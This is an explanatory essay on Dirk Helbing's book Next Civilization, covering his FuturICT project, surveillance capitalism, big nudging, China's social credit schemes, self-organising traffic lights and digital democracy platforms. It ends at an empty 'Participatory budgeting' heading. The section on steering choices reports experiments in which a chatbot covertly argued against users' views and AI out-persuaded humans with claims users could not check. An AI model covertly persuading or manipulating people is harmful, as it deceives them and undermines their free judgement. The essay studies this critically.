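# Dirk Helbing's "Next Civilization: Digital Democracy and Socio-Ecological Finance" (2021)

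## What is the book, and how was it received?

*Next Civilization: Digital Democracy and Socio-Ecological Finance* is a book about digital technology and government by Dirk Helbing, professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich. Springer published it in February 2021, with 14 chapters and 325 pages. Helbing argues that mass data collection and artificial intelligence (AI) are drawing governments and large technology companies towards central control of citizens. To escape dystopia and improve society, he proposes a financial system with several currencies and digital democracy, by which he means online tools that let citizens deliberate, make proposals and decide.

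Helbing (born 1965) came to these subjects from physics, which he studied in Göttingen while extreme-left and extreme-right groups were fighting in the town. In a February 2020 interview for the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study, he recalled a police operation there in which a woman fleeing with tear gas in her eyes ran into a car and died. He felt that everyone talked past each other in the public discussions that followed, and he thought a scholar should define the terms, build a model and draw conclusions from it. He began with pedestrians, analysing their flow as if it were a gas or a fluid. This led to the social-force model, in which a destination attracts each simulated walker while other people and walls repel the walker. Planners now use the model worldwide. He recounts in *The Struggle for Our Future*, his report on his year at the Wissenschaftskolleg,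 that he then studied traffic dynamics, ran an institute for transport and economics in Dresden from 2000, and moved to Zurich in 2007. There he simulated social processes such as the spread of opinions and the emergence of cooperation.

A crowded corridor illustrates the ideas Helbing took from this research into politics. When two streams of people walk through it in opposite directions, people step aside if they meet someone head-on, but have no reason to do so again once they are behind someone going the same way. The crowd soon sorts itself into lanes. Such a crowd is a *complex system*, one whose overall behaviour arises from many interacting parts and is hard to predict from any one of them. The lanes are an example of *self-organisation*, order that arises from local interactions without a central controller.

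Suppose the owner of the building wants the lanes to stay intact at rush hour. She could hire a marshal to assign every walker a path, but that becomes hopeless as the crowd grows. Or she could put a row of posts down the middle and let people keep reacting to whoever is in front of them. The second approach is *distributed control*, which means steering a system through many local decisions and feedbacks instead of one central command.

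Self-organisation can also have bad results. Helbing's standard examples are crowd disasters and phantom traffic jams, which form without any accident or obstacle. In a draft chapter, *The Self-Organizing Society* (2015), he adds financial crashes and argues that better rules of interaction, or fewer cars on the road, can often prevent such outcomes. So he is not asking governments to leave things alone, because somebody has to find the right rules, which he concedes "is not trivial at all".

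### The thesis

Helbing writes that the automation of society will follow that of factories and cars, and he more or less takes this for granted. He distinguishes "two kinds of automation". Under central control, whoever holds the data works out what is best and steers everybody towards it. Under distributed control, technology gives people information and feedback, and order comes from their local decisions. He thinks governments and big technology companies have so far chosen central control.

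According to its chapter summaries, *Next Civilization* begins with diagnosis. Helbing argues that a more connected world is harder to keep stable (Chapter 2), that hidden social forces drive success and failure (Chapter 3), and that no ruler could manage such a world well even with all the data in it (Chapter 4). Chapter 5 covers economic upheaval. Chapter 6 gives a dark interim assessment that includes surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting personal data to predict and influence what people do. Chapters 7 to 11 turn to remedies, explaining how self-organisation works, how it already underlies social order, and what an economy and a society built on it might look like. Chapters 12 and 13 apply this to democracy and capitalism, and Chapter 14, "What's Wrong with AI?", sums up.

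### FuturICT

Helbing had earlier spent several years trying to build a system that, to many outsiders, looked rather like the one he now warns against. He was the scientific coordinator of FuturICT, an entry in a competition the European Commission launched in 2009 for research "flagships" worth €1 billion each over ten years. Scientific American's *Brain Project, Robot Companions among Finalists in Billion-Euro Technology Contest* called that sum unprecedented for academia. According to Swissinfo's *Big data sociology, a trend for the future?*, the EU would pay only half, and member states, partner institutions and industry would supply the rest.

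*The FuturICT Knowledge Accelerator* (2010) proposed a "Living Earth Simulator", a computer model of the planet with up to 10 billion agents (simulated individuals who react to one another) coupled to a simulated or measured environment. Data would come from mobile phones, GPS, search requests, and web and email use. "Crisis observatories" would watch for financial instability, conflict and epidemics, while "moral sensors" and "compliance detectors" would pick up changing social norms. People's worries about the plan were understandable, but calling it a blueprint for surveillance would be unfair, because the document also includes a good deal about protecting privacy, decentralised computing and public participation.

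Critics also worried about prediction. During the bid, Sohn, a columnist for *The European*, mocked FuturICT as a machine for explaining the world. Helbing wrote to him that the project had nothing to do with crystal balls, forecasts or Laplace's demon, the imaginary intellect that knows the state of every particle and can therefore compute the future. Sohn replied by quoting what Helbing had told a Frankfurt newspaper about instruments that would reveal feedback and cascade effects in advance, and asked whether those were not predictions. He had a point, because the 2010 proposal stated that the observatories "could predict crises" and included epidemic forecasting among the planned showcases. After the competition, Helbing more modestly told Swissinfo that the simulator would resemble a weather forecast, with some probability of being right over a couple of days and no value over the very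 long term.

FuturICT was one of six finalists but was not selected. CORDIS, the EU's research service, reported in *Flagships of Science* that the Commission announced the winners on 28 January 2013. They were the Human Brain Project and a project on the material graphene. Helbing told Swissinfo that FuturICT had been "a bit ahead of its time", while research on graphene had won a Nobel prize and the brain project had ten years of research behind it. His colleague Steven Bishop, a mathematician at University College London, said that the press had focused on the possible misuse of data.

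Helbing, the man behind the Living Earth Simulator, later warned against a digital crystal ball. He explains why in *The Digital Society* (2015), a draft of the book's introduction. When FuturICT did not get its funding, he began to fear that governments would enter a "digital arms race" instead of building the open, participatory system the project had proposed, and he wrote the essay "Google as God?" to alert the public. By his account, he never changed his mind, because FuturICT was to be a public platform that protected privacy and the danger lay in closed systems with similar powers.

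That is probably true but incomplete. He kept some of the old programme, and in the essay he still asks for short-term probabilistic forecasts and plenty of real-time data. But he changed two of his positions.

The first is optimisation. In 2010 the applicants wanted supercomputers for the "optimal real-time management of complex systems". By 2013 Helbing wrote that all the computers in the world would never be enough to optimise economy and society in real time. The second is how much data to collect. The 2010 plan called for massive data mining and long-term data gathering, but in *The Self-Organizing Society* he prefers to measure only what a particular feedback needs, often without storing it. He writes there about a system that collects all the data in the world that "we should better not build it", since nobody knows how to use it well. That objection also applies to parts of FuturICT,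 and an open licence and a privacy policy would not answer it.

A smaller successor, FuturICT 2.0, received European funding from 2017. It covered digital democracy and a socio-ecological finance system, both of which Helbing later put in the book's subtitle.

### From essay to second edition

*Google as God?* (2013) outlines most of the later book in only a few pages. Helbing describes the dream that a state or company that knows everything could decide well for everyone, and explains why he thinks it must fail. Systems break down when some parties know far more than others. The computation required grows so fast with the size of the problem that supercomputers cannot optimise even a big city's traffic lights in real time. People who always follow a superior intelligence's advice never learn to decide for themselves. He proposes instead a "democratic, participatory market society" in which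 citizens have access to data and organise projects with one another.

He expanded this in public from late 2014, posting draft chapters on the FuturICT blog and telling readers that he would rather share unfinished ideas than perfect them alone. In April 2015 he wrote in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015) that after production and driving "the automation of society is next". That phrase became the title of *The Automation of Society Is Next* (2015), subtitled *How to Survive the Digital Revolution*. CreateSpace, Amazon's self-publishing service, published the book, according to the reading list in the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's profile *Dirk Helbing*.

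The second edition dates from Helbing's 2019–20 fellowship in Berlin. His project there was a book reconstructing the technological shifts, politics and public debate of digitalisation. When the pandemic arrived halfway through the year, he warned the other fellows that its political consequences would matter more than the medical ones. In his fellowship report, he announces the planned book as complete, under the title "Next Civilization". The book Springer then published was a "much expanded second edition" of the 2015 volume.

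Indirect but fairly consistent evidence suggests that many of the chapters began as drafts in 2014 and 2015. Chapter 4 is titled "Google as God?". Helbing posted *Genie Out of the Bottle* (2014), now Chapter 5, in October 2014, and his drafts of January 2015 correspond to Chapters 1 and 11. In the draft introduction he also mentions a chapter on the "Complexity Time Bomb", now Chapter 2. *Responding to complexity in socio-economic systems* (2015), a paper from April 2015, cites drafts that match Chapters 8, 9 and 10. The evidence for Chapters 3 and 7 is weaker, but their themes, social forces and assisted self-organisation, appear throughout the early drafts.

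That leaves Chapters 6, 12, 13 and 14, which are probably the additions. A bookshop still lists what looks like an earlier plan of *Next Civilization*, with no Chapter 6, a single chapter on digital democracy and democratic capitalism, and a last chapter called "The Future of Human Society". Helbing was evidently still rearranging this part of the book at a late stage. In the summary of Chapter 12 he refers to the "Corona emergency", so he cannot have finished that chapter before 2020.

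If this is right, roughly ten of the fourteen chapters date back to 2013–15, before the present generation of AI systems. Helbing later revised them. In the 2014 draft of Chapter 5, he gave society "just" 20 years to adapt to the digital revolution; in the 2021 summary, he gave it 20 or 30. In the 2015 abstract of Chapter 11, he denied that Big Data was a universal solution, and by 2021 he said the same of "Big Data and Artificial Intelligence". His core argument against central control is still the earlier one about data and complexity, but he developed the political and financial programme mostly in the later years.

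### Reception

No independent review of the 2015 or 2021 edition has been found in a scholarly journal or the press. FuturICT had drawn journalists from several countries, and Helbing appeared often in German-language media while he was writing, but the book itself received little attention. Altmetric, a service that tracks online attention to academic publications, lists 33 readers of Helbing's *Next Civilization* and 15 people who posted about it, 13 of them members of the public and two scientists. These figures measure only attention, and the book may have influenced people who never posted about it.

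Researchers have cited the book. *DAOs of Collective Intelligence* (2024), a paper on decentralised autonomous organisations (groups that run themselves through rules written into blockchain software), lists Chapter 11 and several other works by Helbing among its references. The introduction to a handbook, *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites the whole book. But Helbing's own chair, the Professorship of Computational Social Science at ETH Zurich, is one of the handbook's supporters, so that citation is weak evidence of what outsiders think of his argument.

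## Why does the book see surveillance and AI as a threat to democracy?

Most of Helbing's warnings are in Chapter 6, "A Planetary-Scale Threat". He posted a draft of the chapter in August 2020, and the printed wording may differ. In the draft, he goes through a series of digital technologies, each of which gives somebody a new power over other people, with later ones building on earlier ones. He fears that they will lead to *technological totalitarianism*, his name for a mix of "fascism, feudalism and communism, digitally reinvented".

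### Watching people and predicting them

Helbing begins with the data that companies collect under surveillance capitalism, a term he takes from Shoshana Zuboff's 2019 book. Users click "ok" on terms that hardly anyone reads, and the company offering the service can then record what they buy, where they go, whom they know and what they search for. It also infers things they never disclosed, such as their religion or how they will probably vote. Secret services tap the companies' data, as documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed. Citizens usually cannot find out who holds a file on them or what is in it.

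The next step is the *digital double*, a software agent that learns from a person's data to decide as that person would. With enough of these doubles, Helbing argues, somebody could build a "World Simulator", try out different futures and steer society towards the one they like best, without asking anybody. The simulator resembles the Living Earth Simulator that he had wanted to build with FuturICT, except that his was to be public.

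The data collection is well documented, but the draft is careless with numbers. Helbing writes that a new NSA data centre seems big enough to store up to 140 terabytes about every human on Earth. For almost eight billion people, that comes to about a trillion terabytes, far more than all the storage in the world at the time. He also says that the World Simulator "seems to" exist already. His references for this include a 2007 press report about a war-gaming project, which is evidence that people were working on such a simulator but not that anyone has a working one.

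### Steering attention and choices

Social media algorithms decide who sees a message, so a platform can bury a post without deleting it, or show it to millions. Helbing argues that people who get more information than they can check tend to react to whatever is in front of them, and that platforms trying to keep users online for as long as possible end up promoting fake news and hate speech. He also cites Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people often misjudged the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. A platform that chooses whose opinions users see could create such a majority artificially. This control over what users see gives the platform's owners, and anyone who learns to manipulate the algorithm, influence over which ideas spread.

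Helbing also warns of *big nudging*, his term for steering people's choices with prompts tailored to them from mass data. An ordinary nudge is a small change in how somebody presents a choice. If a cafeteria puts the apples in front of the muffins, more people take an apple. The cafeteria has to use the same arrangement for everybody, but a company with detailed profiles can look for the prompt that works best on each person, who may never notice it. Advertisers, platforms and governments could then change what people do without convincing them of anything. Helbing mentions that "some people" think Brexit was engineered this way.

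Recent chatbot experiments weaken the claim that hidden influence is so powerful. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them, which moved opinion by 21 points.

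The covert chatbot is fairly close to what Helbing describes, since people used it in daily life without knowing its aim. Unlike a news feed, however, it had to wait for a topic to come up. Even one point could decide a very close vote, but a result this small is hard to reconcile with his view of people as "programmable".

It is also doubtful how much big data adds to "big nudging". Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that AI messages tailored to the recipient were much more persuasive than a single generic message. But the evidence is mixed. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, whereas a large experiment the following year found only small effects. If the effects are small, a persuader gains little from mass surveillance.

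AI is now better at open persuasion than the best humans anyone has tested. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The AI moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had picked the issues and had been paid to prepare. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

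The AI did not need subliminal tricks for this. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two were about equally persuasive. This supports Helbing's point about overload, that people can't check everything they are told, more than his point about nudging.

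These effects fade. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI would probably have to keep talking to people to hold them to a view, and most people can end the conversation.

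Helbing's view of who would gain is better supported. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that persuasive AI could strengthen rich companies, campaigns and states, or the firms that build the models and can decide which positions they argue for. It could also help small charities and activists, they add, if it became cheap. So far there is little sign of this outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli looked for real-world cases and concluded there was no evidence of any.

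It is also unclear whether open persuasion threatens democracy at all. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Helbing objects mainly to manipulation. Most of what worked in the experiments looks like argument, but an AI that wins people over with false claims they cannot check falls somewhere between persuasion and manipulation.

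### Scoring people

Helbing concedes that big nudging "does not work perfectly", and thinks this is why some governments want a *citizen score*, a number that rates a person's behaviour or worth and on which their rights or services depend. With a score, the authorities can punish disobedience, so they no longer have to persuade people.

His main example is China, where, in his account, people lose points for paying the rent late, crossing at a red light, visiting their grandmother too rarely, reading critical news or having friends with low scores. Their score determines which jobs they can get, whether they can take a train and how fast their internet connection is. Such a system lets a government punish legal behaviour without a trial, and it gives people a reason to avoid anyone who is out of favour.

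In the draft of Chapter 13, Helbing suggests that such a score could even replace money. If a country had produced a hundred thousand cars, everybody who wanted one would raise a hand, and the state would hand out the cars from the highest score down until none were left. People with middling scores would get some goods, those at the bottom would get the leftovers, and there might be a score below which a person could not survive.

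China has no single national score of this kind. According to *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI on a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, "social credit" covers several separate things: blacklists for serious breaches of the law, a state-run financial credit register, commercial credit ratings, and city schemes that give residents points. Only 19 of about 330 cities run such a points scheme. Helbing seems to have treated all of these as one system.

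*China's social credit score*, by the Berlin think tank MERICS, traces the confusion back to the system's beginning. It explains that the main blueprints did not mention scoring individuals on a large scale, and that the government did not say it would "explore" a personal integrity score until late 2016. The Wire China (2023) reported that many local schemes had changed a great deal or shut down by the end of 2023. But Independent Media Institute (2025) describes national guidelines from March 2025 that call for building social credit fully into economic and social life.

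Some of what Helbing describes does happen in cities that score their residents. Liu and Rona-Tas studied "Meritown", their name for a city of one million people that officials treat as a national model. Every adult there starts with 1,000 points, and 389 rules add or subtract points. People with the top grade get perks such as a discount on heating bills, while police monitor people with the lowest grade. Political behaviour makes up the largest share of the most severe offences, and two-thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the local government, which is legal. The scoring can also be absurd, as when 300 hours of volunteering cancel out the penalty for abusing a family member.

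Other findings fit Helbing's account less well. Two-thirds of the punishable acts were already against some law or regulation, residents can appeal their scores online, and the scheme monitors government employees more closely than ordinary citizens. A discount on heating also affects people far less than a score that decides who gets to eat. Social credit may not be the most worrying part of Chinese surveillance. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* notes that more invasive domestic security platforms have advanced rapidly and under far fewer restrictions.

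Helbing thinks the West is not far behind. He has a point about companies, since lenders rate people's creditworthiness and other firms estimate how much customers will be worth to them, often without their knowledge. But his main example about governments is wrong. He writes that "Karma Police", a programme of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, judges everyone's value for society, and that GCHQ seems to have invented something like the social credit score first.

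The leaked documents describe mass surveillance, which is bad enough, but they show a record of what people read online, with no rating of their worth. The aim, as quoted in Techdirt's *GCHQ's Karma Police*, was "a web browsing profile for every visible user on the internet". In one case, retold in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Profiled*, analysts picked out a listener to an internet radio station in Egypt and looked up which other websites he had visited, among them a porn site and a page about Islam. The name "Karma Police" may have misled Helbing, because it sounds like a system for scoring people's morals, though it is the title of a Radiohead song.

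### Automated policing

If software enforced rules automatically, whoever wrote those rules into it would in effect be making law without a vote in parliament. Speed cameras already fine drivers with hardly any human involvement, and Helbing expects the same for many other things, such as flying, eating meat or smoking. If cash disappeared as well, software could refuse a purchase on the spot. He also imagines an electronic front door that won't open for a tenant who is a few days late with the rent. Apart from the speed cameras, these are forecasts, and he cites no country that fines people automatically for eating meat.

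Police do use data to predict where crimes will happen and send officers there, a practice called predictive policing. Helbing says that the rate of false alarms is "often above 90%". He cites a Süddeutsche Zeitung report on airline passenger screening and an article in the journal First Monday on anti-terror algorithms. Both concern searches for a few dangerous people in a very large population. He gives no figure for the patrols in crime hotspots that he had just described.

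The number is quite believable for searches of that kind. Suppose the police screen a million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack, with software that catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It will flag 9,999 innocent people along with the 99 attackers, so about 99% of the alarms are false even though the software is very good. Someone then has to sort through the list by hand, and Helbing rightly sees room for discrimination in that step. The harm also depends on what happens to the people flagged. He cites a report that Israel's security service, using tracking software built for counter-terrorism, mistakenly sent 12,000 people into quarantine during the pandemic. It does not follow from this report that governments misused health measures to put certain kinds of people under house arrest, as he also claims.

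### The "digital God"

The last step is a superintelligent system, which Helbing calls a "digital God", that knows everyone's wishes and can influence what they think. He expects its supporters to argue that people must obey it because, with the climate and so much else at stake, ignoring the best available advice would be irrational or even criminal. In practice, the power would belong to the people who choose the system's goal and data. Helbing points out in a note that a small change in either could produce completely different commandments, and he thinks central optimisation would fail even if the goal were good.

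Helbing shows that some people do find the idea attractive. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded a church devoted to AI. But Helbing gives no evidence for his suggestion that such a system "probably exists already" and might be hidden behind a global cybersecurity centre. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, and some surely rely on them too much. However, rival companies run those chatbots, and nobody has to do what the chatbots suggest.

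### Conjectures in the draft

Parts of the draft are much more speculative. Helbing suggests that nanoparticles could enter people's brains through food, drink, air or a virus, so that others could read and control their minds. As evidence, he cites a 2013 research abstract by scientists who aimed to measure and manipulate the activity of large numbers of neurons, and news about companies working on brain interfaces. But he calls the idea that the particles would be delivered secretly "my interpretation".

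Helbing also fears that algorithms will one day kill people to relieve overpopulation. He draws on software for medical decisions, the rationing of intensive care in early 2020 and the ethics of self-driving cars. These are real debates about whom to save when not everyone can be saved, and none of them involves a plan to kill people. He says that "some military people" support this way of thinking but names none of them.

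Finally, Helbing traces technological totalitarianism back to Nazi elites who moved abroad after 1945. Operation Paperclip did bring German scientists to the United States, but Helbing offers nothing to connect them with today's data companies.

The printed chapter may not include any of these three ideas. Its abstract repeats the draft's opening almost word for word and mentions none of them, but an abstract leaves out most of a chapter. It is safest to treat them as claims from the draft.

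### A "silent coup"?

In the Chapter 13 draft, Helbing argues that democracy used to be the framework of society and the economy was only one part of it. Businesses sought profit, while courts sought justice and the media sought truth. Digital platforms then spread into all of these areas and reorganised them around profit and influence. "Surveillance capitalism became the new framework of society", Helbing writes, and democracy shrank to a "subroutine". He calls this a "silent coup" and says most people missed it because it was so gradual.

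Taken literally, this is an exaggeration. The European Union has since prohibited social scoring in its AI Act, so legislators can still overrule the companies when they want to. Helbing did not always believe it either. In another blog post from 2020, he wrote that the pandemic had brought people within a millimetre of a totalitarian state, but that they had protected their democracy and refused to give up their privacy, and even Google and Apple had to respect this.

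A more modest version of the claim is much easier to defend, namely that a few companies decide, without any parliament's authorization, what billions of people see and which customers get a good offer.

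## Why does it prefer self-organisation, and how would its digital democracy work?

Chapter 4 is about a "wise king", a ruler who has all this data and wants only the best for the people. In his blog draft of the chapter, Helbing argues that such a king would fail, though he acknowledges the idea's appeal. He lists what the world loses to financial crises, crime, epidemics and traffic jams, and estimates that a computer simulation of society could save more than a trillion dollars a year if it reduced such losses by 10 to 30%.

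### The case against the wise king

The king would have to know what his decisions would lead to. In a complex system, a tiny difference today can lead to a completely different outcome later, which is why nobody can forecast the weather months ahead. Society is even harder to forecast because people react to forecasts. If a government announced that a bank would fail, its customers would withdraw their money before it did. Helbing concludes that the king would have to keep his forecasts secret.

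Helbing concedes that much behaviour is predictable. Phone data can be used to predict more than 90% of where people will be, since most of us go to the same places every day. But the data don't show when people will break their routines, and those are the moments a ruler most needs to know about. A ruler could still look only a few months ahead, act, and correct mistakes, as central banks try to do. Since Helbing still wants short-term forecasts, this argument rules out a grand plan but not a cautious central government.

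He also argues that computers cannot keep up with the growth of data. He says the amount of data doubles every year and processing power every 18 months. Over ten years, data would grow about a thousandfold and processing power about a hundredfold, so the share of data that computers could process would fall to a tenth of what it was. This argument is weak because a government doesn't need all that data to make a decision such as setting a tax rate. Many planning problems are too hard to solve perfectly in real time, but a good solution is usually enough. Delivery companies, for example, don't need to prove that their routes are the shortest possible.

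The argument about goals is better. An optimiser needs a *goal function*, a single quantity to maximise or minimise. In his essay for the website Edge, *Society Is Not A Machine, Optimization Not The Right Paradigm!*, Helbing mentions national product per head, sustainability, peace, lifespan and happiness as candidates. Helbing (2019) points out in *Digital Revolution at a Critical Point* that no science can determine which is right. He adds that whoever pursues one goal neglects the others until one of them becomes a bigger problem than the original one. He blames the climate crisis on the pursuit of national product.

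Judging policies by a single goal can also hide the most sensible option. In this invented example, a city scores three policies from 0 to 100 on each of three goals.

| Policy | Jobs | Clean air | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider ring road | 100 | 30 | 40 |
| New tram line | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Car-free centre | 50 | 100 | 100 |

A planner who cares only about jobs would build the ring road, and one who cares only about clean air, or only about health, would close the centre to cars. None of them would build the tram, although it scores close to the best on every goal.

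Helbing is wrong to suggest that optimisation must ignore all goals but one. If the planner adds up the scores, the tram wins with 280 points, against 250 for the car-free centre and 170 for the ring road. The tram also wins if the planner looks for the most jobs among policies that score at least 80 on clean air. Or the computer could discard every option that is worse than another on every goal and let people choose from the rest.

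But somebody still has to choose the weights. If jobs count less than a third as much as clean air and health each do, the car-free centre beats the tram. The ring road wins only if jobs count more than 23 times as much, so it probably isn't a realistic option. More data about traffic or lungs won't settle whether a job matters a third as much as clean air, because this is a disagreement about values. Only this part of Helbing's argument survives, but I think it is a substantial part. Even if the king calculated very well, he would still be imposing his own priorities. That objection doesn't apply to a parliament that sets the weights and then uses an optimiser.

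Helbing suggests something similar in a discussion paper from September 2019. For example, an algorithm that decides "yes" or "no" from six measurements could return "yes" whenever four or more favour it, but then a slightly different weighting would reverse the close cases. Helbing would automate only the cases with a clear majority and leave the others to people.

Helbing also argues that a king whom everybody obeys won't hear about his mistakes. He says airlines improved safety more by encouraging co-pilots to question the captain than by using the most sophisticated technical controls, and that an official report attributed the Fukushima nuclear disaster more to "our reflexive obedience" than to the tsunami.

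### Traffic lights that control themselves

Helbing's favourite evidence that local control can work better than central control comes from road junctions. A conventional traffic centre cannot optimise a whole city in real time, so it works out a plan for a typical Monday morning and repeats it in a fixed cycle, perhaps with small adjustments. But few Mondays are typical. Helbing (2018) explains in *Digitally Assisted Self-Organization* that the number of cars behind a red light varies by about as much as its average.

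He got the idea for an alternative from crowds at a door. People push through in one direction until the pressure from the other side becomes greater, and then the flow turns round. Helbing and Stefan Lämmer, a doctoral student, designed traffic lights that respond to the "pressure" of waiting cars in a similar way. Each junction follows two rules:

1. Give green to the streams of traffic in the order that keeps travel times at this junction as short as possible.
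2. If any queue grows beyond a critical length, clear it immediately.

Where a busy main road crosses a side street, the first rule alone keeps giving the main road a green light, because stopping forty cars would cause more delay than leaving three to wait. The queue in the side street slowly grows until it blocks the next junction. The second rule prevents this but would work badly alone. In Helbing's comparison, always clearing the longest queue does worse than the traffic centre, as does the first rule alone in heavy traffic. The two rules together do better than the centre.

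Neighbouring junctions coordinate by exchanging measurements. Sensors count the cars that enter and leave each stretch of road, and the next junction can use these counts to predict when a group of cars will arrive and turn its lights green in time. A green wave can form this way without anyone planning it, and it disappears when the traffic changes.

Lämmer took the method to Dresden, where the traffic centre was struggling to manage the area around a busy railway station. It could give cars green waves or give trams and buses priority, but not both. In a simulation, the new lights reduced waiting times by 56% for public transport, 36% for pedestrians and 9% for cars, compared with the city's existing adaptive system. The city then installed them at some junctions, and Helbing reports a 40% reduction in travel times. He does not say how many junctions there were or whose travel times fell,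 and he and Lämmer had applied for a patent on the method, so independent figures would be useful. Still, the simulated result is impressive because waiting times fell for all three groups.

A project with Volkswagen suggests that self-organisation doesn't need everybody to take part. Helbing and his colleagues developed a cruise control that keeps slightly shorter gaps where the road needs more capacity and accelerates faster out of a jam. They expected traffic to flow better even if only about 20% of cars had it.

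The Dresden lights are good evidence for decentralised execution, but they cannot show that people who disagree about goals will reach a good compromise without a central authority. Everybody at a junction wants roughly the same thing, which is to get across soon, whereas voters often want opposite things. These junctions have a goal function too, because engineers decided for everyone that waiting time is what counts and how long a queue may become. Only the execution is local, and drivers obey the lights because they would otherwise crash or pay a fine.

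Another difference is the speed of feedback, which Helbing says must be prompt for this kind of control to work. A traffic light gets feedback within seconds, but a government that reforms its schools may wait ten years to find out whether the reform worked. The comparison is more convincing for systems such as electricity grids, where the goal is fairly clear and measurements arrive quickly.

Helbing's example of sharing a cake is closer to politics. The person who cuts the cake will often end up with the biggest piece if they choose first, but if they have to take the last piece, the pieces come out about equal. This works without measuring anyone's appetite or making the cutter more generous. But someone has to get the new rule accepted, and people who like the old one will resist.

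### How much do people have to care about each other?

Under the second traffic rule, each junction takes account of its neighbours, which Helbing calls "other-regarding". He believes people can work in the same way. In the discussion paper, he interprets "Love your neighbour as yourself" as giving the concerns of others as much weight as one's own, and says this simple principle will be able to create prosperity and peace.

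The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation, shows what such a weight does. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A selfish player defects because this earns more points whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Two selfish players therefore get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

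Now let each player give the other's points a weight *w* and their own points the remaining 1 − *w*. The four outcomes are then worth the following to a player:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 3 | 5*w* |
| I defect | 5(1 − *w*) | 1 |

If the other player defects, cooperating is better when 5*w* exceeds 1, so *w* must be above 0.2. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 exceeds 5(1 − *w*), so *w* must be above 0.4. Above 0.4, cooperation is therefore the best choice whatever the other player does. People can value others slightly less than themselves and still cooperate, since a weight of 40 to 50% is enough.

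The 0.4 threshold depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 5.9 points instead of 5, the weight would have to reach about 0.49. At a weight of one half, the player tries to make the two players' total as large as possible, and so cooperates whenever cooperation achieves that.

It is harder to know whether people have such weights. Helbing reports computer simulations in which selfish agents evolved into ones that cared about others after dozens of generations, provided that parents raised their children nearby. The simulations show that evolution could produce such preferences, but they don't measure how much a taxpayer in Zurich cares about a stranger in Geneva. Also, a generous player who meets a selfish one gets 0 points every time, while the selfish one gets 5. Engineers can program a traffic light to take neighbouring lights into account, but nobody can program citizens, and a democracy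 has to work even when some of them are selfish.

### Platforms for arguing

Helbing thinks that voting every four years is not enough, and that members of parliament often behave like elected kings. In the summary of Chapter 12, he proposes online platforms that support *collective intelligence*, the ability of a group to find better solutions than its members would alone. He describes these platforms in more detail in an interview, *What Digital Future Should We Build?* (2019).

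Such a platform would first collect and organise facts, ideas and arguments about a problem, so that a reader could see the main positions without going through ten thousand comments. Representatives of these positions would then meet at a kind of round table and try to combine their proposals into one that works for most people. Helbing says that adding parts of other proposals to the best one often improves it. MIT has built such a platform, the Deliberatorium, but he admits that these tools are not yet widespread and need to be easier to use. He expects AI to help with that.

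Polis, a platform used in Taiwan, is simpler. In *Human-centered Democratic Innovations with Digital and Participatory Elements*, Hänggli, Pournaras and Helbing (2021) recommend it for deadlocked issues. People write short statements and agree or disagree with other people's statements, but they cannot reply, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software maps the groups of opinion and highlights statements that have support across them.

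The proposal rests on the idea that the combined judgment of many ordinary people often beats that of experts, as long as the people are diverse and nobody manipulates them. Big nudging would therefore damage collective intelligence as well as individual freedom. However, a crowd can only be right about questions that have a right answer. If many people guess the weight of an ox, we can weigh the ox to check. Whether a city should have more jobs or cleaner air has no right answer, as Helbing himself insists when he argues against the wise king. A platform would still be useful for such questions, because it can uncover misunderstandings and help people find a compromise that nobody had thought of.

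### Control over data and algorithms

People can hardly debate freely if a company knows everything about them, so Helbing wants to give them control over their data. Each person would have a *personal data mailbox* that receives all their personal data. They would decide who may use which data, for what purpose, for how long and at what price, and a digital assistant would learn their preferences and manage the settings. Companies would have to compete for people's trust. Small firms and researchers could access data that only the largest companies have today.

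This would be better than clicking "ok" on terms that few people read. But most people would probably leave the decisions to the assistant, and then a lot would depend on who built it.

Helbing and Peter Seele, of the university in Lugano, also proposed that companies publish the code of their algorithms after at most 24 months, with exceptions for security. They argue that the companies would have made about 95% of their profits from the code by then, and that outsiders could check it for discrimination and manipulation. Two years is rather late to discover that an algorithm manipulated an election. If a system learns from data, inspectors would also need to test the trained system, because the code alone reveals little about how it behaves.

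### Participatory budgeting

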